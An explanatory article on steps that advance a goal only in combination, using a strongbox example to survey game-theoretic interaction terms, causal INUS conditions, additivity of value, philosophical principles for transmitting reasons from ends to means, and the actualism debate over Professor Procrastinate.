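# Steps That Advance a Goal Only in Combination with Other Steps

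## What does it mean for a step to help only in combination with others?

Some steps toward a goal help only in combination with other steps. For example, suppose a strongbox holds a prize worth 60. A person can open it with both the key and the code, but not with only one of them. A locksmith can open it without either. The three available actions are getting the key (K), getting the code (C) and hiring the locksmith (L).

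Steps that help only in combination come up in several fields. Philosophers of action ask whether a reason to reach a goal is also a reason to take a step that gets a person only part of the way there. Economists study goods that buyers want only as a set. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A reward often arrives only after many actions, so the agent has to work out which of them contributed to it. AI safety researchers study harmful plans whose steps each look harmless.

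### Ends, steps and the worth of a set

An end is the result a person pursues with a plan; in the example, the end is having the prize. A step is one action, considered as a possible part of a plan, and a plan is a set of steps that someone intends to take to achieve an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that steps can serve an end in several ways. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and registering for a conference meets a condition for attending it. Getting the key is most like registering for the conference, because it meets one of two conditions for opening the box but doesn't open the box by itself.

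Plans are easier to compare when every set of steps has a number. Cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups of players can achieve together, provides a way to assign these numbers. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) describes such a game as a function v that assigns a worth to each subset of players, with a worth of 0 for the empty set. If the players are steps, v(S) is the value of the result when someone takes exactly the steps in the set S. Three steps form eight such sets, including the empty set.

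| Steps taken | Result | Worth v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | box stays shut | 0 |
| K | box stays shut | 0 |
| C | box stays shut | 0 |
| L | box opens | 60 |
| K, C | box opens | 60 |
| K, L | box opens | 60 |
| C, L | box opens | 60 |
| K, C, L | box opens | 60 |

The numbers don't include what the steps cost, so hiring the locksmith counts as 60 no matter how high the fee is. They also don't depend on the order of the steps, since the box opens whether the key or the code comes first. The last row is 60, not 120, because the box holds only one prize.

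### Necessary, sufficient and jointly sufficient steps

A step is necessary for an end if the end cannot come about without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the end by itself. Several steps are jointly sufficient if together they guarantee the end. In an example from Swartz (1997), having four sides, having equal sides, having equal angles and meeting a few further conditions are each necessary for being a square, and they are jointly sufficient.

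The strongbox is more complicated than the square. L is sufficient, and K and C are jointly sufficient. No step is necessary, because the box can be opened in two ways. K is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, although it is plainly of some use.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with diseases that have many causes, and their solution applies here. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes Kenneth Rothman's model, in which a mechanism is a combination of factors that are jointly sufficient for an outcome but no longer sufficient if any one of them is removed. The strongbox has exactly two such minimal sets, {L} and {K, C}. The set {K, L} also opens the box, but it isn't minimal because the key is superfluous. A factor is necessary if it belongs to every minimal set, as the tuberculosis bacterium belongs to every combination of factors that leads to tuberculosis.

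That last example comes from *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, which traces the model back to the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Mackie called a factor like the key an INUS condition. Such a factor is insufficient by itself but is a needed part of a larger condition that is sufficient for the result, and other conditions would also be sufficient. K fits this description exactly. Whether a factor is necessary also depends on the alternatives. If the only locksmith leaves town, K and C both become necessary, though nothing about the key, the code or the box has changed.

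### Complements and substitutes

Necessity and sufficiency are all-or-nothing, but the worths in the table allow a finer measure. In auction theory, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham's *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* calls goods complementary when a bidder would pay more for them together than the total they would pay for each separately, as with a left shoe and a right shoe. Goods are substitutes when the bidder would pay less for them together than that total, as with two tickets to the same performance.

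For two steps A and B, the interaction term puts a number on this:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing)

A and B are complements if the result is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The last term, v(nothing), corrects for any value already present at the start. Suppose the person at the strongbox has 10 in a pocket throughout. Then K and C together leave 70, and each alone leaves 10. Subtracting 10 twice removes the pocket money once too often, and adding v(nothing) puts it back: 70 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 60.

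The formula can also be read in terms of marginal contributions. A step's marginal contribution is the change in worth from adding it to a given set of other steps. The interaction term is what A adds once B is in place, v(AB) − v(B), minus what A adds on its own, v(A) − v(nothing). With no locksmith, the key adds 60 once the code is in place and 0 on its own, so the interaction is +60.

Lehmann (2017), in *Ultra valuations*, defines the term relative to whatever the person already has, and in the strongbox this makes a large difference.

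| Steps compared | Already taken | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and C | nothing | 60 − 0 − 0 + 0 | +60 |
| K and C | L | 60 − 60 − 60 + 60 | 0 |
| K and L | nothing | 60 − 0 − 60 + 0 | 0 |
| K and L | C | 60 − 60 − 60 + 0 | −60 |
| the pair K and C, as one step, and L | nothing | 60 − 60 − 60 + 0 | −60 |

Whether two steps are complements depends on which other steps are in play, so calling them complements without naming those other steps is incomplete. The key and the code are complements only if nobody has hired the locksmith. The key and the locksmith are full substitutes for someone who has the code, since either would finish the job, but they do not interact for someone who lacks it. Lehmann gives a similar example in which a collection of shoes is valued by the number of pairs it contains. Two left shoes are then substitutes for each other if a person owns a single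 right shoe, but useless if the person owns no shoes.

Complementary steps can have some value alone. In an example from Gevaert and Saeys, one player is worth 2, another is worth 4 and the two together are worth 7, so their interaction is +1. The strongbox without a locksmith is the extreme case, in which all the value comes from the combination. Similarly, in auction theory, Lehmann and colleagues call a bidder "single-minded" if the bidder puts a fixed value on one particular set of goods and on any set containing it, and no value on any other set.

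They also describe a seller who auctions complementary goods one at a time, such as a left shoe and then its match. The left shoe sells for almost nothing because bidders fear they will not win the right shoe. The same buyer then gets the right shoe for nothing because nobody else has a use for it. Every bidder has judged each shoe sensibly on its own prospects, yet the seller receives almost nothing for the pair.

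### When each step could carry its own value

Plans would be easier to evaluate if each step had its own value and a plan were worth the total. This property is called additivity. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016), another work on auctions, gives the standard definition: a valuation is additive if the value of every set equals the sum of the values of its individual members.

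The strongbox example violates this rule. K and C are each worth 0 alone, so the pair should be worth 0, but it is worth 60. Assigning other values doesn't help. If we assign 30 to each, the pair's total is correct, but then the key alone should be worth 30, and it is worth 0 because it doesn't open the box. The full set is also worth 60, so the locksmith would get 0, although the locksmith alone delivers the whole prize.

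*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) discusses a related condition, separability, under which each part makes the same contribution whatever other parts accompany it. The key fails this condition too, because it contributes 60 with the code and 0 with the locksmith.

Whether one can freely choose values for the parts so that they add up depends on whether the parts can exist on their own. A sceptic could say that such a choice is always possible, and Brown agrees for some kinds of parts. Nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red, so "being red" never occurs on its own, and the value one gives it makes no practical difference. A bicycle pedal, however, can exist without a bicycle, so there is a correct answer to what it is worth by itself. Brown is discussing the value things have in themselves, but the distinction applies equally well to steps. A person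 can fetch the key and then stop, and the outcome in that case fixes v(K) at 0, so one can't choose a different value to make the sum work.

Gevaert and Saeys define interaction terms for sets of any size, so the calculation can include worth that no single step carries. The worth of a set is the sum of the terms for all its subsets. In the strongbox, only three terms differ from zero: +60 for L, +60 for the pair K and C, and −60 for all three together. The last term corrects for counting the one prize twice, once for each way of reaching it. Taking all three steps is therefore worth 60 + 60 − 60 = 60. Additivity holds exactly when every term for two or more steps is zero.

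### Instrumental and final value

So far "worth" has meant the value of a result. People also speak of the value of the steps themselves, but in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. These explanations must eventually end at something that is good for its own sake, which has final value. A thing has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else.

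Final value is not quite the same as intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often confuse the distinction between final and instrumental value with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic value, and ought to keep them apart. Only the first distinction matters for the strongbox. The prize has final value, or represents whatever its owner will do with it, and K, C and L have instrumental value at most.

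This also shows that additivity fails among the steps because of their causal relations. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that some wholes, which he called organic unities, have a value that differs from the sum of the values of their parts. His example was the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought far more valuable than the consciousness and the object taken separately. Philosophers still argue over whether such wholes exist, but the strongbox example does not depend on the answer, since the box contains only one thing of final value, which is worth 60 however the box is opened.

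Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the world as a web of events linked by cause and effect. Final value, which the entry calls terminal, can usually be assessed at a single event, while instrumental value depends on the event's actual or expected future. For example, getting the same key is worth 60 if the code is certain to follow and there is no locksmith, 30 in expectation if there is an even chance of the code, and nothing if the locksmith is already at work.

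Arbital therefore warns that adding up the instrumental values of all the events in the web gives no meaningful total, because the sum may count some value more than once. This can happen in a chain of steps. Suppose that someone who already has the code telephones to learn where the key is, walks to the right drawer and takes the key out. Each action is worth 60 because of the step that follows it, and all three values of 60 refer to the same prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the earlier links in such a chain add no value of their own to the world, and that finding a shorter route would not make the world worse.

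The same error can occur with parallel steps. If you already have the code, the key is worth 60, and if you already have the key, the code is worth 60. Adding the two values gives 120, but the prize is only 60. *The causal pie model* uses an example from Rothman, in which a lamp shines only if its bulb, wire, switch, power grid and power source all work. Each is fully responsible for the light, so the system contains "500% causality", and the figure can rise without limit as more such factors are included. Each of the five judgements is correct, but it is a mistake to treat them as shares of a whole.

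The table of worths does not include the value of an opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who lends a house for a year to a struggling artist. The artist wastes the year, but one may still want to say that the loan was good because of the opportunity it gave. Similarly, giving the key to a person who could easily look up the code is arguably a good turn, even if that person never does. This is consistent with v(K) = 0, because that entry covers only what results from the key alone, while an opportunity is valuable because of what else could follow.

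### Three questions about one step

When people ordinarily talk about what a step was "worth", they mix up three questions: whether to take it, how much of a past result it produced, and what a learner should conclude from having taken it.

Whether to take a step depends on what it would change. Someone who can get the key for 10 should compare that price with the 60, 30 or 0 above, depending on how likely the other steps are. If the locksmith is already at the door, the key isn't worth getting.

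Dividing a past result among the steps that produced it requires a different calculation. Suppose someone took K and C and won the prize. Removing either step would have lost the person 60, so crediting each step with the loss its removal would cause assigns 120 in total. If the person had also taken L, removing any single step would have changed nothing, and the same method would assign 0, even though the person still won the prize. Dividing the 60 therefore requires another rule. The best known is the Shapley value, which averages a step's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be taken.

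A learner is worse placed than either of these people because it does not have the table. It has a policy, meaning a rule for choosing its actions, and a record of attempts, which it must use to decide how to change the policy. Suppose that on its first attempt it gets the key, never tries the code, and receives nothing. If it gives up on the key for this reason, it will never find out what the key does together with the code. Suppose next that it gets the key, waters a plant, gets the code and receives 60. That attempt alone does not distinguish the watering from the other two actions, so the learner will need further attempts, including some in which it does not water the plant.

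## Does a partial means inherit a reason from its end?

A person who has a reason to get the prize in the strongbox has a reason to open the box. It is less clear whether this person has a reason to get the key, which doesn't open the box without the code. An instrumental reason is a reason to take a step that exists because the step is a means to something else there is reason to do. A transmission principle is a rule for deriving instrumental reasons from the reasons for an end. Having an instrumental reason to take a step doesn't mean that one ought to take it, since the step's drawbacks or other reasons may outweigh it.

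Three versions of the strongbox example help to tell the principles apart. In each, the question is whether the person has a reason to get the key.

- The code will never come. There is no locksmith in town, and the person could look up the code but never will.
- The locksmith is coming anyway. Somebody else has hired the locksmith, who is certain to open the box this afternoon. The person could still open it first with the key and the code.
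- Both routes are open. The person can hire the locksmith, who is certain to succeed, or get the key and then have an even chance of getting the code. There is time for only one of these, and if the person does neither, the box stays shut.

### Necessary means

Kiesewetter and Gertken's *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?* begins with Necessary Means Transmission, a principle that many philosophers accept. Under this principle, a person who has a reason to do something also has a reason to take any necessary means to it.

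The principle gives odd results for the strongbox. If there is no locksmith in town, nobody can open the box without the key, so the principle gives the person a reason to get the key even if they will never get the code. If they could use either a locksmith or the key and code, the key isn't necessary, so the principle provides no reason to get it, although getting it could well lead to the prize. Kiesewetter and Gertken can avoid the first result because they count an act as a means only if it will help to bring about the end. In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White discusses a version without this restriction, covering any act necessary for a worthwhile end.

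Necessary means can also be terrible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a college can improve its policy only by a unanimous vote, and one old don resists every change. Killing him is necessary for improving the policy, but many people would deny that this is any reason at all to kill him. A principle about what one ought to do, rather than about reasons, avoids the problem, because if improving the policy requires a killing, it is not true that one ought to improve it.

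### Any means that helps

People can reach most ends in several ways, and they seem to have reasons for steps along one route even when another exists. Liberal Transmission allows for this. It is the principle that if a person has a final (non-instrumental) reason to do something, the person has a reason to do anything that is a means to it. With both routes open, the person has a reason to get the key and a reason to hire the locksmith. If the code will never come, the key won't help, so there is no reason to get it.

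The usual objection to Liberal Transmission is that it creates too many reasons. Kiesewetter and Gertken imagine a president with a mild headache, who could end it by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill the president and hundreds of thousands of others. Launching the missile is a means of ending the headache, so Liberal Transmission implies that the president has a reason to launch it. John Broome made a similar objection using the example of a hungry person who could either eat lunch or commit suicide.

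Defenders of the principle, including Mark Schroeder, accept that these reasons exist and explain why it sounds wrong to mention them. Saying that there is a reason to do something normally suggests that the reason matters to the decision. The reason to launch the missile is so heavily outweighed that mentioning it would mislead, and listeners mistake the misleading statement for a false one.

Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that people often mention heavily outweighed reasons without sounding odd. Someone who must choose between saving a thousand valuable paintings and saving one other painting still has a reason to save the one, and can naturally say so. They also suggest stating beforehand that "a reason" need not be strong enough to matter. Even then, they find it implausible that a headache is a reason to launch a missile. They consider this a considerable disadvantage of Liberal Transmission,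 but not a refutation.

The principle also has an argument in its favour. Suppose a person is stranded on an island, and you could reach them quickly by boat or slowly and painfully by swimming. You seem to have more reason to swim than to do nothing, which suggests that you have some reason to swim. Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that "more reason" is ambiguous. It can mean that the reasons for one act are stronger, or that the act is preferable once all reasons for and against both acts are counted. There are strong reasons against doing nothing, so swimming can be preferable even if no reason counts specifically in favour of it.

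A different problem arises when someone applies a transmission principle repeatedly. Suppose the keeper of the key will trade it only for the sole written copy of the code, which nobody has memorised. Giving up the code is a means to getting the key, and getting the key is a means to opening the box. If instrumental reasons can produce further ones, the person has a reason to give up the code, even though doing so would keep the box shut. Philosophers call this the problem of subversion. In Kiesewetter and Gertken's example, a reason to make a friend happy becomes a reason to buy him a present, then to steal his money to pay for it, and finally to kill him to get the money.

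Combining the principles for necessary and sufficient means creates a worse problem. Opening the box logically requires that one either open the box or burn down the house, and burning down the house is sufficient for doing one or the other. Applying both principles therefore turns a reason to open the box into a reason to burn down the house, and the same argument would produce a reason for any act. Liberal Transmission avoids both problems because it starts only from final reasons. Killing the friend is not a means to making him happy, and burning down the house is not a means to getting the prize.

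### A reason for a plan, or for some means or other

Under Joseph Raz's facilitative principle, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with an undefeated reason for an action has a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the possible plans that would facilitate it. The principle suits complementary steps, because the key and the code together form a plan and the key alone doesn't. If both routes are open, the person has a reason to take either, but no reason to take both. However, the principle doesn't exclude terrible plans, and Broome directed his suicide example against it.

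Kiesewetter and Gertken propose a weaker principle, Generic Instrumental Reason. On this principle, if you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to take some means to it, but not necessarily a reason to take any particular means. In the headache case, the president has a reason to do something about the pain, but no reason to launch a missile.

One might object that this gives no guidance, since a person can only act by taking some particular means. They reply with the example of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. The ass has a decisive reason to eat one of the piles, but not to eat the left one or the right one in particular. It could still sensibly eat the left pile, because that is a way of doing what it has decisive reason to do. Getting the key can be sensible in the same way when the code will follow.

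They also accept some reasons for particular steps. Under Optimal Means Transmission, a person with a final reason for an end has a reason for any step that is a necessary part of an optimal sufficient means to it. A stricter version, Best Means Transmission, requires the step to be part of every optimal means. They leave "optimal" undefined but take it to depend on effectiveness, efficiency, and how well a means fits the person's other final reasons. If hiring the locksmith is very expensive, the key may belong to the only optimal route, which would give the person a reason to get it. But both principles have a weakness when the code will never come. They still imply a reason to get the key, because it is a necessary part of the only route the person could take, whether or not the person will take the rest of that route.

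### The chance that a step helps

According to Niko Kolodny's principle Means Probabilize, as White quotes it, a reason for an end provides a reason for an act if there is a positive probability that the act, or part of it, will help to bring the end about. The strength of the new reason depends on that probability and on the strength of the original reason. Suppose that getting a prize requires both a key and a code, and that the reason to get the prize has a strength of 60. If we multiply strength by probability, the reason to get the key has a strength of 30 when there is an even chance of getting the code, and zero when there is no chance. Kolodny also restricts the principle to avoid subversion.

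Stegenga argues in *Probabilizing the end* (2012) that a positive probability of the end is far too weak a test. Someone who drinks a great deal of whiskey and gets into a bar fight will probably still live past midnight, but the fight is not a means to living past midnight. Kolodny can answer that the fight doesn't help the person live that long. Stegenga then doubts that the probability adds anything, but in the principle as White quotes it, the probability at least affects how strong the reason is.

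Bedke's *Ends to Means* (2017) gives an example in which that strength seems wrong. A rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and a defence system has already fired one interceptor with a .5 chance of stopping it. You have three options.

| Action | Chance of stopping the warhead | Chance that the action itself helps |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | .5 | – |
| Fire a second interceptor | .75 | .25 |
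| Send an electromagnetic pulse | .7 | .4 |

The second interceptor helps only if the first misses and the second hits, a probability of .5 × .5 = .25. The pulse acts before the first interceptor arrives, so its chance of helping is the full .4. If the pulse fails, the first interceptor still has an even chance, so the total chance of stopping the warhead is .4 + .6 × .5 = .7. Kolodny's principle therefore seems to favour the pulse, although the second interceptor is more likely to stop the warhead. Bedke concedes that a broad reading of "help" might avoid this result, but on that reading "help" would just mean making the end more probable.

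Bedke therefore holds that a means is an act that itself makes the end more likely. Kolodny describes a boxer who always gives himself away before throwing a punch, so that a landed punch is more likely after the giveaway than without it. The giveaway doesn't make the punch more likely to land, so Bedke doesn't count it as a means.

### More probable than what?

An act raises a probability only relative to a baseline, and philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. Stephen Finlay compares the act with what would have happened if the agent hadn't done it. Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, answer with a case called Buttons. Debbie will get what she wants if she pushes button A or button B, but not if she pushes C. She pushes A, and if she hadn't, she would have pushed B. Her desire was certain to be satisfied either way, so on Finlay's account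 pushing A did nothing to promote it.

Behrends and DiPaolo find this implausible, because Debbie did something that guaranteed what she wanted. They add that she has more reason to push A than to push C, and so must have some reason to push A. The first argument doesn't depend on the phrase "more reason", but Kiesewetter and Gertken's point about that phrase weakens the second, since pushing A might be preferable only because there is a reason against pushing C.

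Schroeder's baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Behrends and DiPaolo reply that nobody could then ever have an instrumental reason to do nothing, because doing nothing can't make anything more likely than doing nothing does. But such reasons clearly exist, for example when somebody has arranged things so that you get what you want only if you stay still.

Eden Lin uses the probability just before the act as the baseline. Elson, in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, objects that a person's reasons would then depend on how likely the person already was to act on them. Suppose Debbie has only buttons A and C. If she is 90% likely to push A, pushing it raises the probability of satisfaction from .9 to 1. If she is certain to push A, pushing it doesn't raise the probability, so on Lin's view she has no reason to push it. We then can't explain why she is certain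 to push A by saying that she had a reason and was sure to act on it. Lin doubts that such cases occur, but Elson points out that they are no more artificial than Buttons.

The strongbox example with both routes open shows the same dependence. Getting the key gives a 50% chance of the prize. Someone who was 90% likely to hire the locksmith and would otherwise have done nothing started with a 90% chance, so on Lin's account the key is not a means for that person. Someone who was only 10% likely to hire the locksmith started with a 10% chance, so for them the key is a means, even though the key, the code and the box are the same.

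Stegenga proposes a likelihood ratio instead:

p(step | end) / p(step | no end)

One test divides how common the step is among people who reach the end by how common it is among people who don't. If 80% of people who lose weight have been exercising, and 60% of those who don't lose weight have too, the ratio is about 1.3. On this test, a reason for the end transmits to the step if the ratio is above 1, and more strongly the higher it is. Stegenga claims that the ratio solves Broome's problem, because suicide is rarer among people who avoid hunger than among people who don't, even though suicide makes avoiding hunger more probable.

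The two claims can't both be true of the same probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, a step raises the probability of the end if and only if it is more common among those who reach the end than among those who don't. The ratio therefore measures the strength of a reason differently, but it can't rule out a step that raises the probability. The suicide example seems to work because Stegenga counts only suicides chosen in order to avoid hunger, a different and much rarer event than suicide in general.

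Stegenga also recognises that averages can mislead, since a step may help some people and not others. One remedy, adapted from Nancy Cartwright, requires the step to raise the probability of achieving the end whatever other means are present. Another, adapted from Brian Skyrms, requires it to raise that probability in at least one combination of other means and lower it in none. Complementary steps tend to fail the first rule. The key makes a difference only when the code is available and the locksmith is not, so it fails Cartwright's rule but satisfies Skyrms's.

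Bedke compares each act with the worst the agent could do for the end. An act is a means if it makes the end more probable than the worst available act would, and the strength of its reason is:

strength of the reason for the end × (probability given the act − probability given the worst act)

With both routes open, the worst act is doing nothing, which leaves a probability of 0. The key gets 60 × (.5 − 0) = 30 and the locksmith gets 60 × (1 − 0) = 60. These numbers depend on which acts are available, not on what the person was inclined to do. For example, if you could also destroy the first interceptor in the missile case, so that nothing stopped the warhead, doing nothing would become a means to stopping it. Bedke admits being conflicted about this and regards a baseline of zero as a close second.

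Elson defends nearly the same baseline, under which an act promotes an outcome if the agent could instead do something that would make the outcome less likely. This gives the answer that Behrends and DiPaolo wanted in Buttons, because Debbie could push C. It also makes it very easy to have a reason. Someone with $10,000 who wants to have $20,000 in ten years would have a reason to give away $5,000, since giving away all $10,000 would make reaching that goal less likely.

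Elson accepts this and tries to show that the reason is real by adding another aim. Suppose the person also strongly wants to make some donation, large or small. Giving half and giving everything satisfy that wish equally well, but giving half leaves a better chance of reaching $20,000, so the first aim counts in favour of giving half. The example shows that the first aim can make one bad option better than another, but a critic could still say that it does so by counting more heavily against giving everything.

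### Steps toward an end that will come about anyway

If the locksmith is certain to open the box, getting the key can't make the prize more likely. But the key could still help bring about the end, because the person might get both the key and the code and open the box first. Principles based on helping therefore have different implications for this case than principles based on probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a medical example to argue that a partial means need not inherit a reason from its end. A doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the patient's pain. If the doctor also gives Drug 2, it will first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug, which will relieve the pain. Drug 2 would be part of the cause of the relief, but it is superfluous, because the relief would come without it. Any drawback to giving Drug 2, however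 small, would make giving it a mistake, which suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it, rather than a reason that the drawback outweighs.

Bedke finds a gap in a similar argument by Lin. If an end will come about whatever one does, it might provide equal reasons to act and not to act. These would cancel, and even the smallest drawback of acting would then decide against it. The argument from tiny drawbacks therefore leaves open whether there is a reason to take a superfluous step, and shows only that such a reason could never make taking the step better than omitting it.

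Behrends and DiPaolo think that a superfluous act can still promote an end. In their example, Julie pushes a button that guarantees what she wants, without knowing that Black would have arranged it if she hadn't. Black does nothing, so they find it hard to believe that his mere presence changes what Julie's push achieved. Elson gives an opposing example, in which Smith is certain to die before the end of the century. Shooting him today causes his death but doesn't promote the outcome that he dies this century. The examples are compatible if promoting an outcome differs from producing it. Julie produced the result, but someone deciding whether to push the button wants to know what pushing it would change.

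### White's argument for reasons that include an aim

White argues that these principles wrongly treat reasons to do an act as independent of the purpose for which someone does it. White starts with two simpler views. On the first, intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means. But then someone who pointlessly decided to rotate every square bathroom tile by 90 degrees would have a reason to tear up the floor. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the person creates a reason merely by deciding. On the second view, a good end gives a person reasons to do whatever is necessary for it, regardless of what they intend. White imagines having time to visit only one of two places: the home of a friend, Gilly, to the north, or a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Seeing Gilly would be worthwhile and requires walking north, but for someone who has decided on the exhibition, walking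 north would be a waste of time.

Kolodny's principle seems to solve this. Someone who intends to see the paintings is unlikely to continue to Gilly's house, so walking north probably won't help. On this view, intentions matter because they are evidence of what a person will do next. White's main argument is that this view brings bootstrapping back.

Suppose there is some reason to bring about X and some reason to bring about Y, but it is impossible to bring about both. Acts a, b and c are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for X. Acts d, e and f are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for Y. Nothing else is relevant. White then argues as follows:

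1. The reasons for X support doing a exactly when the person is justified in believing that b and c will follow.
2. The reasons for Y support doing d exactly when the person is justified in believing that e and f will follow.
3. Someone who intends X rather than Y is justified in believing that b and c will follow a, but not that e and f will follow d.
4. Therefore someone who intends X rather than Y has some reason to do a and no reason to do d.

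This holds even if the reasons for Y are much stronger. A person who chose the worse end would have more reason to take steps toward it, simply because they chose it. White thinks this can't be right, because a choice of ends ought to depend on the reasons for pursuing each one, including the reasons for and against the steps it requires. Those reasons can't properly guide the choice if the choice can change them.

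White admits that the argument simplifies Kolodny's view, which requires only a positive probability that the other acts will follow. Suppose the reason for X has a strength of 60 and the reason for Y a strength of 100. Suppose also that the person intends X, so that b and c would follow a with a probability of .9, while e and f would follow d with a probability of only .1. Multiplying strength by probability gives 54 for a and 10 for d, so the worse end still provides the stronger reason for a first step. If the reason for Y had a strength of 1,000, d would get 100 and the person would have more reason to do d than a. When reasons are weighted by probability, then, intending X still affects which first step the person has more reason to take, but a strong enough reason for Y can outweigh that effect.

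A defender of the predictive view could reply that the person should compare whole sequences of acts, which Bedke allows to count as options. The sequence d, e and f gets 100 and the sequence a, b and c gets 60, whatever the person intends, so the intention doesn't make X the better choice. It affects only the value of taking d alone, which is less promising if e and f are unlikely to follow. This reply answers White for someone choosing between complete plans, but White's objection still applies to someone who decides one act at a time.

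White's own solution includes the aim in what the reason supports. If there is a reason for an end and an act is necessary for it, there is a reason to do the act in order to achieve the end. The pleasure of seeing Gilly is a reason to walk north in order to see her, whether or not one intends to, but it is not a reason to walk north for some other purpose. Deciding to see the paintings therefore doesn't create or strengthen any reason, but walking north is still a mistake for someone on the way to see them.

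For steps that are neither necessary nor sufficient, White considers whole courses of action. Making a dinner reservation isn't necessary for thanking someone, since a card would do, and it isn't sufficient either. But it is part of a course of action that would be sufficient, so there is a reason to make the reservation in order to thank the person by taking them to dinner. The course of action must not contain anything superfluous. For example, a reason to give a wedding toast is not a reason to give the toast and then do a comic dance.

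White uses a comparison to answer the objection that a reason to walk north in order to see Gilly is a reason to walk north. A meeting at nine o'clock is a reason to arrive just before nine. Arriving just before nine means arriving before noon, but it would be misleading to call the meeting a reason to arrive before noon, because someone who came at eleven wouldn't have done what the reason supports.

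Another objection adapts an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants a lethal dose of a drug, the only thing that will bring relief, and the doctor would give it out of revenge. It would be absurd if the doctor's motive removed the reason to give the drug. White answers that the doctor still has a reason to give the drug in order to relieve the pain, whatever the doctor intends. A doctor who gives it for revenge isn't doing what that reason supports.

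### Verdicts on the three cases

On White's principle, a person has a reason to get the key even if they will never get the code, because they still could. The reason is to get the key in order to open the box with both. Someone who sincerely intends to do this but will certainly give up halfway still has that reason on White's principle, but has none on Kolodny's. If the locksmith is coming anyway, White's result depends on what counts as superfluous, since the key is needed to open the box with the key and code, but the person would get the prize without it.

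The table shows whether each principle gives a reason to get the key. The probability-raising accounts treat getting the key as a single option, followed by whatever the person would then do.

| Principle | The code will never come | The locksmith is coming anyway | Both routes are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary Means Transmission, as White states it | yes | no | no |
| Liberal Transmission | no | yes, if the key would open the box first | yes |
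| Raz's facilitative principle | only as part of the plan of key and code | only as part of that plan | only as part of that plan, as an alternative to the locksmith |
| Optimal Means Transmission | yes | no, if waiting is the better means | only if key and code are an optimal route |
| Generic Instrumental Reason | no | none specific to the key | none specific to the key |
| Kolodny's Means Probabilize | no | yes, if the key would open the box first | yes, in proportion to the chance of the code |
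| Finlay's baseline | no | no | only if the person would otherwise do nothing |
| Schroeder's baseline | no | no | yes |
| Lin's baseline | no | no | only if the prize was less than .5 likely beforehand |
| Stegenga's ratio | no | no | yes on Skyrms's rule, no on Cartwright's |
| Bedke's worst act | no | no | yes, with a strength of 30 |
| Elson's minimal baseline | no | no | yes |
| White's principle | yes, to get it in order to open the box with key and code | unclear | yes, to get it in order to open the box with key and code |

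## Should an agent take the first step if it may not take the rest?

Some people could carry out a whole plan but would stop after the first step. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), adapting a case by Holly Goldman. A journal invites Procrastinate to review a book. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although he could. That would be the worst outcome, because the book might then get no review. If he declines, the journal will find a less suitable reviewer.

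Philosophers disagree about whether Procrastinate ought to accept. "Ought" here means what he should do all things considered.

### The value of the first step

The strongbox raises the same problem once the steps have costs. Suppose there is no locksmith, and the key and the code cost 10 each. Buying both leaves the person with 60 − 20 = 40, buying neither leaves 0, and buying only the key leaves −10. Suppose also that someone who has the key goes on to buy the code with probability p. Buying the key is then worth

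−10 + p(60 − 10) = 50p − 10

The cost of the code is inside the brackets because the person pays it only if they buy the code. The result is positive only if p is above 0.2. For example, the key is worth −5 if p is 0.1 and 15 if p is 0.5.

Although anyone who has the key can turn 10 into 60, p can be below 1 because the code may no longer be for sale, or because the person may be lazy or distracted, or may lose interest. The philosophical dispute is only about failures that are up to the person. Suppose there is an even chance that the code will still be for sale, and a 0.3 chance that the person will buy it if it is. Then p is 0.15 and the key is worth −2.5. If we count only the risk that the code sells out, p is 0.5 and the key is worth 15.

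### Actualism

Actualists hold that what people ought to do depends partly on what they would in fact do next. In the simple version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a person ought to do something if what would happen afterwards is better than what would happen after any alternative. Procrastinate therefore ought to decline. In the strongbox example, an actualist takes p as given and recommends the key only if p is above 0.2. Writers usually assume there is a fact about what the person would do, which makes p either 0 or 1, but the same reasoning works for probabilities in between.

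The best argument for actualism is that ignoring what an agent would later do can be disastrous. In one version of the example, the professor must decide whether to agree to comment on a graduate student's job paper. If the professor agrees and then does nothing, the student will get no job offers and commit suicide. It seems reckless to agree merely because one could write the comments. Christopher Woodard gives a similar example about self-interest. Smith is afraid of flying and would never board the plane if he bought a ticket. Buying the ticket seems foolish, and Woodard finds it hard to believe that such predictions matter differently in morality than in self-interest.

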